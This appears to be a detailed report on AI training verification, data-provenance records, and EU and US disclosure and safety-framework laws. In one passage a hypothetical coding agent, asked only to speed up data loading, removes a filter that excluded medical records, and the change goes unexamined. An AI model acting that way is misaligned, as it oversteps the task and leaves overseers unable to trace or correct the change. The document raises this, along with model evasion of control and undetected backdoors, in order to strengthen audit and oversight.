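Training a large model involves an enormous number of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each one among thousands of small tasks and may combine the results in whatever order they finish. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that GPU models also divide the work differently and have memory of different sizes and speeds. Even with the same software, data order and random seed, three types of GPU produced different weights. A difference in one bit changes the hash entirely, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish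 an honest record from a fraudulent one. Accepting results that are merely close would let a forger make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance.

Tests have the same problem. A company usually processes many requests in one batch, and the batch's size may affect which calculation method the software chooses. A model's answer to a test question can therefore depend on what other people asked at the same moment. Existing software has a mode that prevents this, but *Detent* (2026) found that it increased delays to between 1.59 and 6.34 times the normal level with one widely used program and between 2.83 and 10.3 times with another. *Detent* introduces a faster method that keeps most of the fast calculations and chooses between them independently of the batch.

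Developers can also make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes giving each part of the processor its own space for partial sums and then adding them in a fixed order, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this mainly to find faults and keep training stable, so auditability may partly be a by-product of good engineering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. However, the repeatable settings cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89% for one common way of dividing larger models among GPUs.

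These methods make reruns match on the same type of hardware. To let an auditor rerun training on different GPUs, Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at higher precision than the model needed, round the results, and record which way it rounded whenever the choice was close. The auditor then rounded the same way in those cases, and three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

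Exact matches also mean that disputes take little computation to settle. The trainer and auditor each build a Merkle tree over their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then only has to repeat the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

### Checking the training itself

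Research on closing the gap began with schemes that rerun a sample of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier reruns selected segments of the training.

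A dishonest developer can easily fake a training record, for instance by claiming that training began with the final weights. Choi and colleagues block this by calculating the random seed from the hashes of the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one document changes the entire training run that should result.

They also found a way to choose which segments to retrain. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer says came just before it. If the model does no better than usual on that text, the developer probably did not use it. With a 1% sample, the tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

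The tests are good at detecting declared data that the developer skipped. They are much worse at detecting undeclared data, such as the pirated books, because a verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. Retraining reveals extra data in the segments the verifier picks, but a developer who adds a modest amount to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them.

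*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run while it happens. The software writes a signed, append-only record of each update to the model, with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the results match. For a model of 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to affect the model.

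Checking 1% of updates works because a developer who cheats usually has to falsify many of them. A single falsified update has a 1% chance of being checked. With 100 falsified updates, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The weak point is the checking program, which runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it, but a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might be able to. Liu and Sharma's largest model also has only about a hundredth as many parameters as the one in the example.

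Cryptography can remove the need to trust the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it, but the proof is slow to produce. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step run that takes less than an hour would take two to four weeks.

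Proving a test result takes far less computation than proving how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer first commits to a checkpoint by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights and doesn't show how the developer trained the model. But it ties the score to one checkpoint, which matters more than the training history for many safety claims.

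Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend proofs to the largest training runs. An auditor's device would record the traffic between the developer's computers, providing the missing independent record, and the developer would have to prove that randomly chosen training steps match it. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and many of today's frontier models involve one or both.

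Attested hardware is closer to practical use. A protected processor calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer, so an outsider can verify which program is running. Older versions protect only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers training a large model entirely inside them often impractical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer chips that extend the protection to the GPUs and the links between them. Attestation doesn't identify the data a program uses, so the program must hash the data as it reads them. The outsider must also trust the chip's maker, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

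The most realistic combination for a frontier developer today is to give hashes to an outsider during training, make the calculations repeatable, and let an auditor choose which segments of training to rerun on the company's own hardware. This would make it much harder to invent a whole training history, though it would not reliably expose a small amount of hidden data.

### How record-keeping fails

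Most bad records come from ordinary mistakes rather than fraud. For example, a team might run its safety tests on Monday, continue training to fix a formatting problem, and release Friday's checkpoint with Monday's results. If the weights are public, anyone can catch this by hashing them and comparing the result with the hash in the test report. If customers reach the model only through the company's servers, an auditor needs access to those servers to make the same check. The company can prevent the mistake by setting its release software to block any checkpoint whose hash does not appear in the signed approval.

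Teams tend to lose data lineage when they combine datasets. For example, someone may merge six collections, remove duplicates and save the result under a new name without carrying over the licences. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative's survey of widely used datasets, which found ambiguous or missing licence and attribution information. Synthetic text needs a lineage too, including the model that wrote it and the prompts. Without one, a developer cannot work out how much computing to count under Recital 111 of the AI Act. An auditor can test lineage by picking a few documents from the final dataset and asking the company to trace each back to its source.

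Some teams write their records only when an auditor or regulator asks. They rely on memory and old chat messages, and the resulting records usually make the process look more orderly than it was. Lodging a hash of each record with an outsider exposes this practice, because the hash's timestamp shows only that the record existed by that date. If a risk assessment is dated March but its hash is timestamped November, the company needs to explain the gap. A late reconstruction can still be useful if the company labels it as one.

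AI coding agents can make it hard to tell who changed the code and why. Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, records an author's name with each change, but it takes that name from a setting on the author's computer. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the data-loading code, and the agent removes a slow filter that excluded medical records. The change appears under the engineer's name, although the engineer never read it. Six months later, nobody can tell an auditor why the filter was removed or whether anyone decided to remove it.

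Giving each agent its own account would at least separate its work from human work. The record should also contain the agent's model and version, its instructions, and the people who requested and approved the change. SLSA's rules for source code help here: Level 2 covers the history of changes, Level 3 requires continuously enforced technical controls, and Level 4 adds review by two people. An approval means little if the reviewer clicks through hundreds of changes a day. An auditor can check whether reviewers understood what they approved by choosing several changes to the data filters or safety tests and asking the reviewers to explain what those changes do.

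### Retention, deletion and trade secrets

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. For general-purpose models, Article 54 requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep a copy for the same period. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for signatories to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years. California's SB 53 has a narrower requirement that a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published safety document keep the full text for five years.

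These duties cover documents, but they do not clearly require a company to keep the training data or old checkpoints that an auditor needs to rerun training or tests. A company can therefore comply with the retention rules and still be impossible to audit in depth.

Data protection law can require companies to delete data. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires and often gives people a right to have their data erased. An exception covers data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation, but a company would struggle to rely on it for raw training data that no law requires it to keep. Under the AI Act, a company that uses sensitive personal data to detect bias must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

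With a Merkle tree, a company can delete a person's file and still let an auditor verify every other file. The company keeps the root and adds a signed entry to its log with the file's position, the date and the reason for the deletion. However, a rerun of any segment that used the deleted file will no longer match. The log should hold no personal data, since nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain.

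A hash can reveal a file's contents if they are easy to guess. If a file contains only a name and a date of birth, an outsider can hash likely combinations until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and deleting the number when it deletes the file.

Keeping good records while protecting trade secrets is easier than companies sometimes suggest. A developer can publish the root hash of its dataset on release day without exposing the contents, then show chosen files to an auditor in confidence. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. If a developer also publishes the hash of the full document, a regulator who later obtains that document can confirm that it is the original.

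## Documenting a model and its training data

Most of a company's hashes, checkpoints and signed approvals stay inside the company. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to turn part of that material into four documents: a technical file for regulators (Annex XI lists its contents), information for businesses that build on the model (Annex XII), a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand these documents and fine providers that supply inaccurate information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to keep the four documents consistent. Mistakes are likely when engineers write the technical file and lawyers write the public summary.

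### What regulators and business customers receive

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its signatories commit to recording the required information on a standard form, which combines Annex XII with the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

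Crosses beside each field of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* indicate who may see the answer. These are some of the fields:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
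| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it looked for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

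For the model in the example, the AI Office would see a parameter count of 2.0 × 10^11, while the company making the hiring tool would learn only that the count is between 100 billion and 500 billion. Business customers should receive their version of the documentation without asking, but regulators have to request theirs. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for items it strictly needs.

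The form is short, with recommended lengths that add up to about 3,000 words, including 20 for the model's architecture and 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices. It has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, which would tie the description to one set of weights. However, the company only has to fill this in "where available". The form has no field for test results. Under Annex XI, only providers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluations to regulators, so the documentation for other models can include less about performance than a model card from 2018.

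These gaps matter most to the toolmaker. It has to find out whether its tool discriminates, but only regulators receive the company's account of how it looked for bias and its description of the languages, regions and subjects in the data. Under the code, the toolmaker can ask for anything else it needs to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. A signatory must normally answer within 14 days, though it can still protect its trade secrets. A toolmaker that suspects a breach can report it through a channel the European Commission has opened for businesses that build on other companies' models.

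### The fuller file for a high-risk system

From December 2027, the toolmaker will also need its own technical documentation. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write this documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which are much more demanding than Annex XI's because they concern a known use and the people it affects.

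The toolmaker must explain the system's general logic, its main design choices and what the system optimises for. It must describe its training data in datasheets, the format that Gebru and colleagues proposed, including how it labelled and cleaned the data. It must also explain how it used any model from another company. The file must state the tool's expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom employers will use it, and its possible discriminatory effects. It must also include the signed test reports and describe the arrangements for human oversight, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

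Suppose the tool ranks applicants over 50 too low. The language model's developer could complete the Model Documentation Form without measuring this, but the toolmaker would have to test for it to complete an honest Annex IV file. Even then, the toolmaker might not be able to tell whether the fault came from the model's training data or from its own changes. Neither file is public, so an applicant would have to rely on a regulator to read them.

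### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that use. Article 53 requires a provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

The code's copyright chapter turns this into specific commitments. A signatory's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not get around paywalls, and they must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial pirates. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The signatory must take steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works, publish information about its crawlers and accept complaints from rightsholders.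 Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* notes that the final text made several commitments absolute, where earlier wording had asked only for "best" or "reasonable" efforts. It also stresses that a company can follow the code and still break copyright law.

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so it does little for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Signatories also commit to respecting other widely accepted opt-out signals, such as those in an image's metadata. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission plans to publish an agreed list of these signals and review it at least every two years.

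The crawling commitments leave a large gap because they cover crawlers that the signatory runs or hires, but not datasets that somebody else has collected. Copyright law still applies to those datasets, but the signatory has not promised to check them for opt-outs in the same way. Publishers may also worry that opting out of AI training will hurt their position in search results. The code only encourages companies that run search engines to prevent this.

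The code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require them to publish the policy itself. A website owner can still check whether a company follows part of its policy by blocking the company's crawler in robots.txt and then looking for that crawler in the server's logs. This works only if the company has disclosed the crawler's name and uses no other crawlers.

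### How detailed the public summary must be

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the public summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the required detail depends on the source of the data:

- **Overall size.** The provider chooses one of three bands for each type of content. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.
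- **Public datasets.** It must name and link to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. It can describe the others in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** It need only say whether it has licences from rightsholders and for what types of content. The rightsholders already know about their own agreements.
- **Other private datasets.** It must list the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describe them.
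- **Data from its own crawlers.** It must give the crawlers' names, purposes, behaviour and dates, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A small or medium-sized company lists 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** It must say whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describe those products.
- **Synthetic data.** It must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output it used, and give some information about other models it used.

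The provider must also explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources or identify individual works.

Under these cut-offs, a company can leave large datasets unnamed. Suppose it uses public datasets totaling 5 trillion tokens of text. It must name each dataset with more than 150 billion tokens. A collection of 100,000 novels, at 130,000 tokens each, has 13 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total. The company could include it in a general description of its smaller datasets, even if somebody had compiled it without the authors' permission.

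If the company's crawler took text from 2 million domains, the company must list 200,000 of them. An illustrator's forty-page site would probably be among the 1.8 million left out. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule. "Top 10%" might be taken to mean the domains that together supplied a tenth of the content, which could be a few hundred very large sites. The longer list is the better reading, because the separate limit for small companies is plainly a share or number of domain names.

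A company can avoid the domain list by using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The template treats such an archive as a public dataset, so the company gives the archive's name and a link instead. An outsider can search the archive for a website, but must first find out which edition the company used, because Common Crawl regularly releases new ones.

The provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change the summary. The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deficient summary. The Office will check whether the provider has filled in the template correctly but not whether the training data included a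 particular work, so a summary that omits a large number of pirated books could pass the check.

### What companies have published

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, has been looking for these summaries and grading them. According to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published one by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. Tech Policy Press reported that month in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025.

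The number of known summaries rose after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, covered 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had no known one. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, whose summaries were missing in August, had published them by then. Some of the increase may reflect longer searching, since the researchers found several summaries almost by accident. Summaries for some of the 46 models may also exist on pages that nobody has found.

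The August findings allow a comparison of several companies' summaries, field by field:

| Field | What the template requires | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The name of each model and version | Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models; Google used one for a broad family |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset | Most providers named Common Crawl but not the edition |
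| Crawlers | The name of each crawler | Mistral gave none |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains crawled | No provider listed specific sites |
| Collection dates | The latest month in which the provider obtained data | Anthropic gave an end date for "some data" |
| Illegal content | Measures to avoid or remove it | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters; xAI mentioned none for child sexual abuse material |
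| Place of publication | A visible place on the website, and with the model | OpenAI used a general help page about the AI Act |

The vague wording is as harmful as the blanks. If Microsoft says it "may use" a filter, an auditor can't check the claim, because no evidence could disprove it. Google covers a family of models in one document, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. The Commission's notice allows models to share a summary only if its contents would be identical for each.

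By December the researchers had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Eleven earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse. The French developer Pleias received an A+ on both measures for two small models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. No summary from these three companies scored above a C for usefulness.

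The grades reflect the researchers' reading of the law, and the AI Office might accept less. Leaving the domain list blank is harder to defend, at least for a company that runs crawlers, because the template plainly requires the list. The easiest improvements are to follow the template exactly and link to the summary from each model's own pages, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) recommend in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

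### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has required a training data summary since 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics it must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, in ranges if necessary
4. what types of data they are
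5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. when the developer collected them, and whether it still does
11. when it first used them
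12. whether it used synthetic data

The list in California's AB 2013 includes some direct questions that the EU template lacks, such as whether the data contain copyrighted material. For a large language model the answer is almost certainly yes, so an author learns little from it. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and does not require domain lists or crawler names.

California's law has wider coverage than the EU's. It applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. There is no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open models, though the law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, including by fine-tuning that materially changes how it works or performs.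 A small firm that fine-tunes the company's model into a public writing assistant could therefore have to provide a summary in California, although its changes would be far too small to make it a provider in the EU.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The summaries that large companies have posted so far are brief. In its summary, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI also uses broad groups. An illustrator could not learn from either summary whether the company trained on a particular drawing.

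### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. In its complaint it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three constitutional claims. It says the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

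On 4 March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which a state needs less justification to compel than most other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win.

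That is the latest ruling on the merits of xAI's request. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force during the appeal. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the district court has paused the main case until the appeal ends.

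In the appeal, xAI says that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answers that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where bias might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

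If California accepts summaries as general as those from OpenAI and xAI, developers lose few secrets, but consumers can hardly use the information to compare systems. If it demands enough detail for a real comparison, the state can better argue that the law serves a useful purpose, but xAI's trade secret claim also becomes stronger. xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice, which somewhat weakens its case because it suggests that the company can describe its data in general terms without ruinous harm.

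### What rightsholders need and what developers could lose

Rightsholders want to know whether a company used their work so that they can object, negotiate a licence or sue. They also need the names of crawlers in time to block them, because a work's influence is hard to remove from a model after training. In March 2025, a group of major copyright holders complained that a draft of the EU's code "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" (Fortune, 2025). The final code has firmer commitments on piracy sites and opt-outs, but it does not give rightsholders a list of works used in training.

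A lawsuit doesn't guarantee a full account of a model's training data. As the defendant in a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Developers reply that finding good data is expensive and that a rival could save much of the cost by reading their disclosures. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. This argument is strongest for the proportions of a data mix and the methods used to filter it, which take expensive experiments to work out, and weaker for the names of large public websites, which any competitor can find. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the campaign group CAIDP,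 objects to xAI treating material it obtained from other people as its own secret. A dataset can still be a trade secret if its value lies in the selection, even when others own every item in it, but that doesn't explain why an author shouldn't be able to ask whether a particular book is in it. Disclosure can also give plaintiffs evidence of infringement, which harms the developer but doesn't justify trade secret protection.

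The EU's size bands mostly protect developers. A company that trains on 20 trillion tokens would report the same range as a rival that trains on 60 trillion. Open Future, a European digital policy group, had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for accepting approximate ranges. Exact figures would help researchers who study how models depend on data, but they would not help novelists find out whether their books were used.

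Domain lists are more useful to rightsholders, especially newspapers and other large publishers whose sites are likely to be near the top of the list. They are less useful to individual artists, whose work is often on small sites or on platforms they don't control. A Reddit user who sees "reddit.com" on a list can't tell whether the company took a particular post.

In its confidential filing, a company gives the AI Office more detail than it gives the public, including how it obtained its data and its rights to third-party datasets. This protects trade secrets well, because officials must keep the information confidential. It helps rightsholders only indirectly, and even the confidential form does not require a list of works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little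 attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The training summary is a good example, since one short document is supposed to serve authors, people whose personal data the company used, researchers, competitors and businesses building products.

Providers would serve authors better by answering individual questions than by publishing a longer document. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they collected training content from a domain missing from the published list. These answers would reveal little to competitors, especially if anyone asking had to show a connection to the site. But the recommendation is voluntary and covers only domains. A stronger version would let authors submit a work to an independent body, which would search the provider's data in confidence and report whether the work was there. The search would have to recognise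 altered copies, so matching hashes would not be enough. It would also work only if the provider handed over all its data, which even good training records cannot guarantee.

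## Publishing a safety framework and a report at release

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois each require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with every new frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because their texts are so alike and developers will release the same models nationwide.

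All three laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover bias in a hiring tool, no matter how many applicants it affects.

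### What a framework must contain

The text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must address:

1. how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practices
2. the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them
3. the safeguards it applies in response to the test results
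4. how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. when it updates the framework, and what counts as a substantial modification of a model
7. how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens
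10. how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests. Suppose the company in the example writes that it "evaluates cyber capabilities using appropriate methods and applies proportionate safeguards". That addresses the second and third subjects, but an auditor could hardly ever show that the company had breached it. An auditor could check a more specific commitment, such as giving only vetted customers access to a model's strongest cyber features if the model completes half of a fixed set of 100 hacking tasks.

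An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required "specific detail" on testing procedures, according to the digests of the bill's versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closer to that draft. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives the state a better argument that a vague framework breaks the law.

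The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding. Only the state attorney general can enforce this duty. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold for large developers.

A developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would allow a company to raise a threshold, release a model under it the next day, and tell the public almost a month later. A careful company would publish the change before releasing the model. Outsiders can catch unannounced changes by archiving each version of the framework and comparing them.

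### What the report must say

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The laws don't require outside evaluation, so a developer may report that no outside evaluators took part.

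A system card can serve as this report, which makes it a legal document. The laws forbid all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large ones from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. They make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework and wrongly says it complied might therefore escape liability for the statement but still be liable for the violation.

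Developers can redact the documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company could justify removing the hacking tasks, since publishing them might help attackers and would spoil the test for later models. Removing the score or the threshold would be harder to justify.

The differences between the states are mostly in the details:

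| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of large developers' risk summaries | Any | Any | Machine-readable |
| Who receives summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
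| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois name only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report would apparently face no fine under them.

New York's law was once much stricter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly independent audits and banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version of March 2026 dropped both provisions and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. As a result, none of the three states forbids a developer to release a dangerous model. A company could report that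 its model poses a serious risk and release it anyway, if its framework allows this. The amended law does let New York's new office make rules, a power California's agency lacks, and the office may consider requiring further reports or publications.

### The EU's confidential report

The EU's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the whole code, while xAI signed only this chapter. Providers that did not sign, such as Meta, must show the AI Office in another way how they handle these risks.

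Signatories also write a framework, then send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report must explain why the provider considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use the samples to check whether a model that failed a hacking task lacked the skill or refused to try.

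In the American states, the public gets summaries, and officials don't automatically get the full assessments behind them. EU officials get a much fuller report, but signatories to the EU code need to publish only a shortened version, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code also commits signatories not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves, which the AI Office can challenge.

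A company that releases in both places should write the EU report first and take the public system card from it. If separate teams write the two documents, they may report different scores for the same test.

### A release procedure

The company in the example could meet these duties with six steps:

1. List the ways the model could cause each kind of catastrophic harm, and choose the tests before anyone has seen a score.
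2. Test the exact checkpoint that customers will get, after compression and with the same tools. Measure its capabilities with the safeguards off, then test the safeguards separately.
3. Put every result in a table beside the framework's threshold and the safeguards that the framework requires at that level.
4. Have the responsible executive sign a decision that cites the table and the checkpoint's hash, and record any objections.
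5. Publish the report before opening access, and send the AI Office its version.
6. Compare each later update with the last version that had a report.

The third step is harder than it looks when a score is close to the threshold. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards at 50% of the 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 46. The standard error of that score is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05

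or 5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 56%, so the test has not shown that the model is below the threshold. The framework should specify in advance what happens in such cases. The safest rule is to apply the safeguards whenever the upper end of the range reaches the threshold. A company that finds this too strict can run more tasks and narrow the range.

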